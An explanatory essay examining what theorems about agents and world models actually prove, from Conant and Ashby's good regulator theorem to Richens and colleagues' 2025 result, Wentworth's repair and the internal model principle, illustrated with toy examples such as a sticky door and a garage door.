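# Must competent agents contain world models? What the theorems assume and what they prove

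## What do these theorems claim, and what terms do they use?

According to a few theorems in control theory and the theory of artificial intelligence, any agent that does well enough at enough tasks in the right kind of environment must contain a model of that environment. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a thermostat, a robot, a chess program, or an animal.

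The oldest of these theorems is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Several new proofs followed between 2024 and 2026. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved the version that most later papers extend or respond to.

People have argued over the claim for decades, partly because accurate models of real systems are hard to learn, and an agent that plans with a model can do no better than the model allows. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligence can do without representation, because the world is its own best model and a loop of sensing and acting can produce intelligent behaviour. Richens and colleagues grant that capable agents trained without models largely support Brooks's view, but they offer their theorem as proof that general agents can't do without a world model. Engineers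 already cite the theorem as such proof. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents language models that simulate terminals, websites and phones, uses it to describe world models "not merely as useful but as necessary" for general-purpose agents.

Whether the theorem can carry that much depends on its exact terms.

### A robot at a sticky door

For example, a robot might face a sticky door. The door has two states, closed and open, and the robot has two actions, push and pull. Pushing the closed door opens it with probability 0.3. Pulling the open door always closes it. Pushing the open door or pulling the closed one changes nothing.

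The door is the robot's *environment*, meaning everything the agent acts on. Richens and colleagues describe an environment by a set of states, a set of actions and a *transition function*, P(s'|s,a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. For the door, P(open|closed, push) = 0.3 and P(closed|closed, push) = 0.7, and every other probability is 0 or 1. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action (the *Markov property*), so after ten failed pushes, the eleventh still has a 0.3 chance of opening the door. Richens and colleagues also assume that the number of states is finite, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The door meets these assumptions, and the robot can reach either state from the other because a push can open the door and a pull closes it.

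A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action. "Push whenever the door is closed" is a policy that depends only on the present state. "Push five times, then give up" requires memory of past attempts. A policy can also involve chance, such as "push with probability 0.8, otherwise pull". Two robots with different wiring have the same policy if they would act alike in every situation, so knowing a robot's policy is not enough to know its wiring.

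A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a stated goal as an additional input, so one agent can pursue many goals. Someone might ask the robot to open the door at its next step, to open it eventually, or to open it, shut it and open it again. The *goal depth* is the number of sub-goals the agent must meet in order, so open-shut-open has a depth of three. A goal can also allow alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, the agent can either fix the machine or find an engineer.

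The standard of competence in most of the recent work is the *failure rate*, δ, also called normalised regret. An agent has failure rate δ if, on every goal in the set, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could achieve. Suppose the goal is to have the door open at the next step, and a push opens it with probability 0.3. The best policy always pushes, so the best achievable chance is 0.3. A robot that pushes with probability 0.8 succeeds with probability 0.24, which is 80% of the best, so its δ is 0.2. It still counts as fairly competent, although it leaves the door closed 76% of the time, because δ does not penalise bad luck that no policy could avoid.

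An agent that never randomises can also fall short, by picking the worse of two routes. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives the example of a walker on a row of five cells. Its steps sometimes fail and leave it in place. The goal is to reach either end of the row and return to the centre on the next step, and the layout allows a move from either end to the centre in one step. A walker that always steps left succeeds with the same probability that a single left step works, and the same holds for the right. If left steps work 25% of the time and right steps 30%, the walker that always steps left has a δ of 1 − 0.25/0.30, or about 0.17.

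In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds the meaning of "world model" still "surprisingly ambiguous", since people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and even action policies. Richens and colleagues define a *world model* narrowly, as an approximation of the transition function in which no probability is off by more than some bound ε. This definition is a good default. With ε = 0.05, a model of the sticky door gives a successful push a probability between 0.25 and 0.35. With ε = 1, it could give any probability, so even a completely inaccurate approximation would count as a model.

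In a Markov environment, one-step probabilities are all an agent needs to predict several steps ahead, because it can chain them. For example, if each push leaves the door closed with probability 0.7, three pushes in a row leave it closed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34.

### Model-based and model-free agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. Researchers in the field classify methods by whether the design includes a model. Zhu defines a *model-based* agent as one that explicitly learns or uses a predictive model and plans with it. A model-based robot at the door might push it 100 times, see it open 31 times, store the estimate 0.31, and use that estimate to decide what to do. A *model-free* agent learns its policy directly from experience, or learns scores for its actions, with no explicit component that predicts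 what the environment will do next.

These labels describe how people built and trained the agent, and they don't determine what it ends up containing. Suppose the model-free robot earns one point whenever the door opens at the next step and nothing otherwise, and keeps a running average of the points each action has earned at the closed door. Its average for "push" will settle near 0.3, which is the value of P(open|closed, push), though no engineer put a model there. The example is contrived, since the reward coincides with the event whose probability is in question. But it shows that training an agent without a model doesn't rule out its containing what a model would contain, so the training method alone can't refute a theorem about what competent agents contain. Richens and colleagues state their result for any agent that meets the performance standard, whatever its training or architecture.

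### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

Engineers have known for decades that a model is *enough* for competence. If the agent can see the state and knows the transition function, dynamic programming (a method that splits a long decision problem into a sequence of small ones) produces an optimal policy under suitable assumptions, as Zhu sets out. For example, a robot may have to get to the other side of a door quickly, either by pushing the door or by taking a detour that always takes five steps. If each push opens the door with probability 0.3, the door takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, pushes on average. A robot that knows that probability can work out that it should stay and push.

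The theorems concern the converse, whether a robot that behaves well *must* contain the probability that a push opens the door. On this one task it doesn't have to, because pushing until the door opens is better than the detour whenever a push works more than one time in five. The same rule would be right at 0.25 or 0.9, and a designer could have built it in on a guess. The robot's success therefore shows only that the probability is above 0.2.

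The same gap appears when the agent cannot see the whole state. Textbook theory shows that the agent can then act optimally using only a belief state, which gives a probability for each state the agent might be in. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that these classical results are constructive. They show that an optimal controller *can* use beliefs, but leave open whether a good controller could work without them. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, make the same distinction between a statistic that is sufficient and one that is necessary.

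No list of successful planners can therefore establish the necessity claim, because a proof has to cover every agent that meets the standard, including designs nobody has thought of. A single competent agent with no model would refute the claim. Nobody in this debate holds that every task requires a full model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) starts from the observation that some tasks clearly do not, and replaces the yes-or-no question with a quantitative one: how much information about the world can someone extract from an optimal policy for a given goal?

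### Selection theorems and representation theorems

Decision theory has an older family of results that are easily confused with these theorems. A *representation theorem* shows that choices obeying certain axioms can be described as if they came from beliefs and utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the two standard cases. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences among lotteries with known odds. They showed that if the preferences satisfy four axioms, the agent maximises expected utility under some assignment of utilities. One of these axioms is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A. Leonard Savage did not assume known odds. From preferences that satisfy his axioms, he derived both a utility function and a unique probability function, which people usually interpret as the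 agent's beliefs.

Savage's axioms constrain only how an agent's choices fit with one another, so the beliefs his theorem derives from those choices need not be an accurate model of the world. Suppose the robot is offered bets on whether its next push will open the door, and it always bets as if the chance were 0.9, when the door actually opens three times in ten. Its choices can still satisfy every axiom, and the theorem will then attribute to it the belief 0.9. Richens and colleagues make a similar point with a policy that picks actions at random. It may be possible to fit beliefs and utilities to that policy too, even though an agent doesn't have to learn anything about the world to act at random.

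A *selection theorem* assumes that an agent succeeds in the real environment and derives something about the agent's internal structure. It is called a selection theorem because any process that selects for good performance, such as training or evolution, will also select agents with that structure. Nayebi uses the term for his own results and credits this style of argument to the researcher John Wentworth.

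The two kinds of theorem can differ in a single definition. Richens and colleagues measure the agent's success by the environment itself, but they note that the same mathematics works if success is measured by the agent's own model of the environment. The result is then the agent's subjective model, whether true or false. For the overconfident robot, this altered version would return a value near 0.9. The original version guarantees nothing about that robot, because an agent so wrong about the door will do badly on some of the goals the theorem requires it to do well on.

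### Five blanks

The theorems share the claim that competent agents must contain world models. They differ widely in the class of environments, the tasks, the standard of competence, and the definitions of "model" and "contain".

| | Environments | Tasks | Competence | "Model" | "Contain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Finite, fully visible, every state reachable | All goals up to depth n | Failure rate at most δ on every goal | Transition function, within an error bound | An algorithm can compute it from the policy |
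| Cifuentes | As above, and partly hidden ones | A smaller set of such goals | As above, for agents that may randomise | As above | As above |
| Nayebi | Finite, fully or partly visible | Either-or bets on what will happen | Low failure rate on average | Transition function if the state is visible; otherwise the distinctions that the bets test | In the policy, or in memory if the state is partly hidden |
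| Yamin and colleagues | Several, and the agent must infer which one it is in | Goals across all of them | Close to the best value for every goal in every environment | Whatever tells apart environments that demand different actions; next-state probabilities under an extra condition | In memory |
| *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* | n states, m actions in each | One reward | Exact optimality | n log m bits of information | In the policy |

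The blanks depend on one another. The mutual-information result requires an optimal policy, but for only one task, and it recovers correspondingly little. By its formula, an optimal policy for the door, with two states and two actions, carries two bits about the world, one binary choice for each state. Two bits can record that pushing is right when the door is closed, but not the probability 0.3. Richens and colleagues allow an imperfect agent but require it to handle a large set of goals, which lets them recover the probability itself, to within an error. As Nayebi remarks, no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test, so a robot that never has to deal with doors can be excellent at its job and know nothing about them.

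A model may also be accurate for some transitions and not others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers each entry of the transition function separately. It includes a construction in which an agent falls short of the standard on goals it could achieve, and a wrong model of the environment explains its policy as well as the true model does.

"Contain" is the term whose meaning readers are most likely to overlook. For Richens and colleagues, it means that someone who could give the robot any goal and watch its choices could calculate the 0.3. They say this shows that the policy encodes a model, but not whether the agent plans with it. Yamin and colleagues mean something closer to storage. For example, a robot might face one of two doors that look identical, one of which opens only when pushed and the other only when pulled, and have to find out which it is by trying. If the robot goes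 on to do well at both, its memory must differ between the two cases by the time it knows what to do, because what it sees is the same in both. Conant and Ashby's use of "model" in 1970 was looser than any in the table. By Richens and colleagues' account, a regulator that responds to every state with the same action could qualify.

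## What does the good regulator theorem prove?

By 1970, engineers were building models of systems they wanted to control, such as the air traffic around New York, but they saw model-building as one approach among several. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that a model was necessary. They expected a proof to show designers how to start work on any controller and to give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain regulates the conditions an organism needs to survive.

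### Three variables and a measure of success

The theorem involves the state of the system (S), the regulator's response (R), and the outcome (Z), which S and R together determine. A regulator is a set of probabilities P(R|S), which give the chance of each response in each state. For example, suppose the weather (S) is sunny or cloudy with equal probability, and the regulator can open or close a room's blackout blind (R). The outcome (Z) is a dark room if the blind is closed, a bright room if it is open on a sunny day, and a dim room if it is open on a cloudy day.

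Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the *entropy* of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum is over the possible outcomes, and entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when one outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin toss, and about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

A regulator that always closes the blind makes the room dark every time, so the entropy of the outcome is 0, the lowest possible. Another regulator might always close the blind on cloudy days but toss a fair coin on sunny days to decide whether to close it. The room is then dark with probability 0.75 and bright with probability 0.25, which gives an entropy of about 0.81 bits.

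### The proof

The main step in the proof is a lemma that, in any one state, an optimal regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes. The coin-tossing regulator does mix them on sunny days, sometimes producing darkness and sometimes brightness. It can lower the entropy of the outcomes by closing the blind more often on those days, because darkness is already the more likely outcome overall.

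The same move is always available, because entropy is *concave*: a blend of two probability distributions has at least as much entropy as the two have on average. So when a regulator shifts probability between two outcomes, the entropy is lowest at one end of the range. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy, and if the two are equally likely, a move in either direction lowers it. Any regulator that mixes outcomes within a state can therefore be improved, so it is not optimal.

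The lemma still allows some randomness. Suppose the room has a grey blackout blind and a black one, and either makes it completely dark. A regulator could choose between them by coin toss and still keep the entropy at 0. Conant and Ashby exclude this regulator by asking for the *simplest* optimal one. Whenever several responses lead to the same outcome in a state, the regulator can always use the same one without changing the entropy. Doing this for every state leaves exactly one response to each, so R is a function of S.

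The theorem proves only that there is a mapping h: S→R, in Conant and Ashby's notation. They call such a regulator a model because its actions are "the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

The regulator that always closes the blind satisfies every condition. It maps both "sunny" and "cloudy" to "close". By the paper's definition, it is a model of the weather. Yet it would behave the same way if it had no information about the weather, and nobody could learn anything about the weather by watching it.

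### How little "model" means here

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, the philosopher Imran Thobani uses a similar case to argue that the definition is too permissive. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator, but it doesn't model where the hole is. Its angle is still a function of the hole's location, because a constant is a function of anything.

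Conant and Ashby recognize that "model" is hard to define. They work through examples, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map that gets only the connections right, and find no natural boundary between models and non-models. They remark that one could make almost any claim true, including the one in their title, "simply by adjusting the definitions", but they believe their own case is still worth stating.

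In their abstract, Conant and Ashby claim more than they prove, writing that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be *isomorphic* with the system. In mathematics, an isomorphism usually matches the parts of two things one to one and preserves the relations between them. The mapping in the theorem can send many states to one response, so it can lose any amount of information about the state. Conant and Ashby add that the modelling is stronger when the regulator and the system react to the same disturbance, but their formula for that case also permits a constant mapping.

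Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, explain the intuition behind the definition, which is that a model should behave like a coarse-grained version of the thing it models. A regulator with a single response is the coarsest version, so even a doorstop, which they describe as achieving its goal by merely existing, would count as having a model.

A one-to-one mapping would still be far less than what Richens and colleagues call a world model, which approximates the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Conant and Ashby's proof covers a single round, in which a state occurs, the regulator responds and an outcome follows. The regulator doesn't have to predict anything, because it receives the state as an input.

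### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes the regulator can choose a separate response for each state, so the regulator must always know which state the system is in. A garage door shows what happens when the regulator lacks this knowledge. Its one button closes the door if it is open and opens it if it is closed. Each evening the door is equally likely to be open or closed, and a controller can press the button once or leave it alone. With a perfect sensor, the controller can press the button only when the door is open, so the door always ends up closed.

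Suppose the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. The controller's best policy is still to act on the reading, which leaves the door closed on 90% of evenings and gives an entropy of about 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit without the sensor. But when the door is open, the controller presses the button only 90% of the time, because the sensor reads "closed" the other 10%. Its response is therefore not a function of the state, and the theorem's conclusion is false for this controller, even though it is optimal and the sensor reading fully determines its response. Redefining S as the sensor reading doesn't make the theorem apply, because the reading and the response together no longer determine the outcome.

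Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that correct an error after it happens from regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance. A cow's brain corrects an error when it generates more heat because its blood has cooled. If cold air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cold and its body responds before the blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby regard correction after the event as an inferior method that can never bring the entropy to zero. They concentrate on regulators that sense the cause, though they expect much of their argument to apply to both kinds. A household thermostat corrects after the event, since it reads the room temperature it regulates. This makes it an awkward illustration of the theorem, but people still use it as one. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that minds are computations, for example, cites the thermostat as a system that contains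 a model in the theorem's sense.

Another problem with entropy is that it doesn't measure whether outcomes are good. Conant and Ashby begin with a more natural standard, under which a regulator succeeds if it keeps the outcome within a set of good events, such as a hunter's shots hitting a pheasant. They then switch to entropy, partly because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. The outcomes of a hunter who hits nine birds in ten have an entropy of 0.47 bits, while those of a hunter who misses every bird have an entropy of 0, which makes the second hunter a perfect regulator by this standard.

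Thobani reads this choice charitably. Keeping an outcome within a narrow target often requires keeping its entropy low, and Conant and Ashby may have thought that holding the outcome steady was the hard part, while where to hold it was a matter of preference. This reading fits the garage door, because a controller with a perfect sensor can guarantee an open door as easily as a closed one by reversing its rule. But in the room with the blind, darkness is the only outcome the regulator can guarantee, so the regulator with the lowest entropy always keeps the room dark, even if the person in it wants to read.

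The theorem doesn't need entropy. Success could instead mean staying within the good set or earning the highest expected score on some scale. A regulator that always knows the state can choose a best response to each state and always use it, so some optimal regulator is again a function of the state. The conclusion holds under all three standards because it is so weak. It is only that an agent with complete information about its situation never needs to act at random.

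The theorem also covers only regulators that reach the exact minimum. Suppose a regulator always closes the blind on cloudy days, but opens it at random on 1% of sunny days. The resulting entropy is about 0.05 bits, which is close to perfect, but the theorem doesn't apply to this regulator. Richens and colleagues' theorem includes a failure rate to cover agents like this one. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) judge that the premises of Conant and Ashby's theorem are very unlikely to hold in real settings, and that the theorem doesn't seem immediately useful for understanding neural networks.

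The simplicity condition requires only that the regulator not randomise within a state. Thobani doubts that this matches what an engineer would call simple, since a regulator without noise may take more work to build than one with some. The condition also doesn't favour regulators whose responses depend on the state. In the room with two blinds, one regulator might always close the grey blind, while another closes the grey one on sunny days and the black one on cloudy days. Both respond to each state in a fixed way, so they are equally simple by this standard. If Conant and Ashby had asked for the fewest distinct responses, the condition would have favoured the regulator that always closes the grey blind.

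### The title and the result

The title claims that *every* good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Conant and Ashby concede in their comments on the theorem that some equally successful regulators are not models, and describe these as unnecessarily complex. Thobani states the result as a conditional, that if a good regulator exists, at least one good regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. Virgo and colleagues also conclude that the theorem doesn't prove the title's claim, and they credit John Baez and John Wentworth with pointing this out earlier in blog posts.

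Conant and Ashby nevertheless end their paper by declaring that the brain "must" model its environment and that this is no longer open to question. Many later writers have relied on this broad claim. Thobani cites a 2013 paper by the psychologist Martin Seligman and colleagues, who treat the theorem as proof that the brain needs internal models, by which they mean representations that let it simulate possible futures. He also cites a 2020 guide for new robotics students, which uses the theorem to argue that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

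The wording has also shifted from *being* a model to *containing* one. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) restates the theorem as the claim that a good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system. *From Maps to Metabolism* says the theorem has no bearing on consciousness, but grants that it establishes the need for an internal model. The theorem doesn't prove that need, because Conant and Ashby's mapping relates the system's states to the regulator's responses, and nothing in the proof requires a copy of the system inside the regulator.

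The theorem is easier to defend as advice about where to look for a good regulator. Conant and Ashby point out that a designer who can see the full state need only search among the mappings from states to responses. The room with one blind has four such mappings, since each of the two kinds of weather can go with either of two responses. A designer who also considered randomised regulators would have infinitely many to compare.

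The word "model" also fits some systems better than others. If no single response works in two different states, the mapping has to be one to one, and the response reveals the state. For example, if the garage door controller with the perfect sensor presses the button, the door must have been open. The hunter's task is similar, because a shot that hits a bird on the left will miss one on the right. The theorem contains no condition that limits it to such systems, though they help explain why the claim in the title looked right. Wentworth later proposed conditions that force a regulator to store a more substantial model, and control theorists developed a stricter related result, the internal model principle.

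### How much must a regulator sense?

Another way to rescue the idea is to ask how much information about the system a regulator needs. The physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd answered a version of this question in 2000. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare *open-loop* control, in which the controller acts without sensing the system's state, with *closed-loop* control, in which it senses the state first. Let X be the state before the controller acts, and let C be the controller's own state, which determines its action. Their bound is

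ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_closed is the amount by which a controller that senses the state reduces the system's entropy, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction any action could achieve without sensing. The last term, I(X;C), is the *mutual information* between the system and the controller, which is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces the uncertainty about X. Each bit the controller senses can therefore remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

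The garage door has the same structure as Touchette and Lloyd's main example, in which a controller can either flip a binary digit or leave it alone. The door's position starts with 1 bit of entropy. Pressing the button without looking swaps "open" and "closed", so it removes no entropy and ΔH_open is 0. A perfect sensor supplies 1 bit, which lets the controller reduce the entropy to 0. A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits, which lets the controller reduce the entropy to about 0.47 bits. In both cases the entropy falls by as much as the bound allows.

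The proof in their longer paper depends on treating a controller that senses the state as a collection of controllers that don't. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, reason as follows:

1. Once the controller has sensed something, the remaining uncertainty about the state is H(X|C) on average.
2. From that point its action works just as an open-loop action would, except that it starts from a narrower range of possible states. It can therefore remove at most ΔH_open more.
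3. The final entropy is then at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open. Subtracting this from the initial entropy H(X) gives the bound, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

For step 2 to work, ΔH_open has to be the largest reduction from *any* starting distribution, not just the system's actual one. Suppose a system has four equally likely states, and an action merges two of them and leaves the other two distinct. The action removes half a bit of entropy if the controller takes it without observing the state, but a whole bit if the controller has already learned that the system is in one of the two states that merge.

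The bound also explains why the regulator in the room with the blind can ignore the weather. Closing the blind leads to the same outcome from either state, so it removes all the uncertainty without sensing. The same is true of a garage door with a separate "close" button. A controller needs to sense the state only to remove whatever uncertainty its available actions can't remove without sensing.

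Touchette and Lloyd also make a weaker claim about low entropy than Conant and Ashby did. They call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control and acknowledge that control requires more.

Even when the bound requires information, the controller's state only has to be correlated with the system's present state. A magnetic switch on the garage door, wired to press the button whenever the door is open, supplies the full bit. The switch stores nothing about what the button does and couldn't be used to predict where the door would be after two presses. The installer had to know that the button reverses the door, or find the right wiring by trial and error.

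## Which added conditions make a regulator need a model?

The magnetic switch on the garage door needs no memory because it senses the door when it acts. A regulator that gathers information first and acts later loses any information it doesn't store. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, uses this delay to derive a stronger theorem. He considers the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics, but argues that a regulator must build a model if four conditions hold.

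### Remembering before knowing the task

Wentworth first drops the assumption that the regulator sees the system's state, S. It sees only some data, X, such as a sensor reading. The *posterior*, P(S|X), is the probability of each state given those data. If two readings lead to the same posterior, responding to them differently makes the regulator more complicated without raising expected utility. The simplest regulator that maximises expected utility therefore responds to the data only through the posterior. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this result covers the garage door controller with the unreliable sensor.

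Wentworth wasn't sure whether the same holds for regulators that minimise entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) explains the difficulty. A regulator that maximises expected utility can choose the best response to each reading separately. But whether a regulator that minimises entropy should aim for an open or a closed door after one reading depends on how it leaves the door after the others.

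This first repair doesn't force the regulator to calculate any probabilities. An engineer could wire a controller to turn each reading directly into a response, and it would behave exactly like one that worked out the posterior first.

So Wentworth adds the delay. The regulator receives X and stores a summary of it, M. Then a second piece of data, Y, arrives and sets the task. The regulator has to choose its response from M and Y alone, because X is no longer available. The theorem has four conditions:

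1. The regulator's responses maximise expected utility exactly.
2. The data arrive in two rounds, and the regulator has to carry the first round forward in M.
3. M contains as little information as possible while still allowing the best response to every task.
4. The tasks are varied enough that, whenever two values of X give different posteriors, at least one task has different best responses for them.

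The calculation also treats Y as independent of the state, so learning the task tells the regulator nothing more about the system.

Under these conditions, M is the same for two values of X exactly when their posteriors are the same. If the posteriors differ, some task has different best responses for the two values. M must then differ too, because otherwise the regulator would respond to both in the same way and get at least one wrong. If the posteriors are the same, every task has the same best response for both values. A different M for each would then store information the regulator never uses, which would violate the third condition.

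For example, suppose a camera photographs a garage in the afternoon, and that night a controller has to decide whether to send a guard to close the door. If the door is open and nobody closes it, the owner loses $100 to thieves. Sending the guard is worthwhile when the chance that the door is open, multiplied by $100, exceeds the guard's fee. There are five kinds of photograph:

| Photograph | Chance the door is open | Fee of $20 | Fee of $50 | Fee of $80 |
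|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Don't send | Don't send | Don't send |
| B | 30% | Send | Don't send | Don't send |
| C | 30% | Send | Don't send | Don't send |
| D | 70% | Send | Send | Don't send |
| E | 90% | Send | Send | Send |

If the fee is always $50, the controller needs to store only one bit, "send" or "don't send". If the fee can be $20, $50 or $80, and the controller doesn't learn which until night, it needs four labels, or two bits. A and B call for different decisions at $20, as do D and E at $80. B and C can share a label because they give the same probability that the door is open. Since the door is either open or closed, that probability fixes the whole distribution, so the controller now has one label for each distribution that can occur.

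The labels don't have to be probabilities, though. The controller could store a colour for each row and look up what to do. Its decisions after photograph B also show only that the chance is between 20% and 50%, so they would be just as good if the chance were 40%. Someone would need to see its decisions at many more fees to narrow the range.

A commenter on Wentworth's post raised the related objection that quite different systems can have the same optimal M, so M alone is not enough to recover the posterior. Recovering it also requires the regulator's rule for responding, so the commenter concluded that the regulator as a whole encodes the posterior.

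Another commenter thought Wentworth had been too lenient about entropy, since a predictable outcome can still be a bad one. Someone replied that an analyst can redefine the outcome to include coin tosses, with more tosses for worse results, so that minimising entropy also means avoiding bad results. But the participants agreed that Conant and Ashby's proof fails under this redefinition. Wentworth's theorem avoids the problem because it uses expected utility from the start.

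### How much depends on scarce memory

The third condition makes M a model rather than a record. A controller with plenty of storage could save the photographs and interpret them at night, once it knew the fee. It would make the same decisions, and its memory would still contain enough information to compute the posterior, but it wouldn't have to compute anything before the task arrived.

Real agents don't compress their memories perfectly, so the exact theorem describes an ideal case. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* makes a looser argument that needs only a limit on memory. Suppose an agent stores as many solved situations as it can and, in a new situation, copies the response from the most similar one. This works if similar situations call for similar actions and the stored examples are close enough together. In a sufficiently varied environment, most new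 situations will be too far from any example. Training or evolution will then favour agents that work out what situation they are in. The argument describes pressure towards a model but doesn't prove that every successful agent has one.

Readers of Wentworth's post also discussed neural networks. In one proposed mapping, X is the training data, M is the network's weights, Y is a new input, and S is whatever the network has to predict. One reader doubted that real training data would satisfy the fourth condition, since some differences might never affect the best answer, and expected the weights to store whatever had mattered in training so far. Wentworth broadly agreed, but said that each application would require carefully matching the parts of the network to the variables in the theorem. He had also moved on to the harder question of when a regulator's model mirrors the *structure* of a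 system rather than just its overall behaviour.

Whether M is a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense depends on what S includes. In the garage example, S is only the door's position, so M carries no information about what any action does. If S included the chance that a push opens a sticky door, and enough tasks depended on that chance, M would have to keep track of the evidence about it.

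### The internal model principle

Control engineers had already reached a stronger theorem another way, by requiring perfect performance over time. In the mid-1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the *internal model principle* for linear systems, whose equations involve only sums and constant multiples of the variables. They showed that if a controller eliminates error completely in the long run, and keeps doing so despite small changes in the *plant* (the thing it controls), then it must reproduce the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

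Suppose x is the difference between a room's temperature and its target. Sunlight pushes the temperature up with a constant strength d = 1, and a controller can heat or cool the room by an amount u. The temperature difference changes at the rate

x′ = −x + u + d

With no control, x settles at 1. A *proportional* controller sets its output u in proportion to the error. If its gain is 9, then u = −9x, so x′ = −10x + 1, and x settles at 0.1. Raising the gain to 99 reduces the error to 0.01, but no finite gain removes it, because cancelling the sunlight requires u = −1 and a proportional controller produces no output when the error is zero.

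A controller that always applied u = −1 would remove the error only while nothing changed. If the cooler delivered 90% of its rated power, x would settle at 0.1 again.

An *integral* controller keeps a running total of past error, w, which grows at the rate w′ = x. Let u = −9x − w. The system can settle only when w stops changing, which requires x to be zero. At that point w is 1 and u is −1, which cancels the sunlight. If the cooler delivers only 90% of its power, w settles at about 1.11, and the error is still zero. If the sunlight doubles, w settles at 2.

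The integrator counts as a model because it follows the same law as the disturbance. A constant disturbance satisfies d′ = 0, and once the error is gone, the integrator satisfies w′ = 0. A disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave follows a different law, so an integrator would leave some of the wave in the temperature. To remove it, the controller would need an oscillator with the same frequency. The wave's height and timing wouldn't have to be built in, because the error would adjust the oscillator until it matched.

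The need for such a component is clearest when the controller's only input is the error. Once the error reaches zero, that input carries no further information, but the controller must keep cancelling the disturbance, so it has to generate the cancelling signal by itself. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, compares this to advice Mark Twain received as an apprentice river pilot, to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one before his eyes. Wonham adds that if perfect regulation has to survive small changes in the system, the controller needs error feedback as well as an internal model.

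The controller copies only the source of the disturbance, which is the part of the environment it can't influence. Nothing in the integrator represents how quickly the room loses heat or how strong the cooler is. The designer does need to know enough about the plant to keep the system stable, since the error would grow if the effect of u were reversed. But the controller itself could satisfy the internal model principle and contain almost none of the transition function.

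### Does the general version assume its conclusion?

Wonham's 2018 paper also extends the principle beyond linear systems, to any system with a finite number of states that changes in steps. He calls the source of the disturbance the *exosystem*, and he assumes four things:

1. The whole system eventually settles into a pattern in which the exosystem's state determines the state of everything else.
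2. The error is zero from then on.
3. While the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
4. The exosystem's state is detectable from the sequence of the controller's states.

He concludes that each state of the exosystem corresponds to a different state of the controller, and that the two move in step. If the disturbance cycles through four values, the controller has to cycle through four matching states.

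A reader of Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* complained that the theorem just seems to assume its conclusion. Harwood largely agreed, but said the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they regulate successfully.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, find the first assumption hard to justify in practice. Without it, they can still show that the controller models the whole settled system, including the plant and itself, but not that it models the environment in particular. They also note that many control strategies violate the third assumption. For example, a controller that keeps a room within one degree of its target despite random draughts has to keep reacting even while the temperature is acceptable, so it never runs on its own.

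Thobani argues that even a system that meets all four conditions may have no model in any useful sense. One of his examples is a bicycle's suspension spring on bumpy ground that gradually levels out. The spring's length corresponds exactly to the height of the ground, but only because the ground is pushing on it. Without the ground, the spring couldn't be used to simulate the terrain ahead.

Thobani argues that it is not enough to require that the exosystem have no influence on the controller once the error is zero. The counterexample is a radioactive rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach for good, and a low one drags it to the seabed. The rock's location records which kind of wave came first, and its steady decay acts as a clock. From these two facts one can work out the height of every later wave, so the rock satisfies the conditions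 with no further influence from the sea. Thobani concludes that a genuine model has to make predictions that some agent can use.

Harwood (2025), in *Seven ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, gives a simpler example, in which two accurate clocks sit in different towns. Each models the other by Wonham's standard, but if someone hits one with a hammer, the other keeps running as before. Harwood also notes that the general theorem excludes randomness, covers only the good states, and never requires the controller to affect anything.

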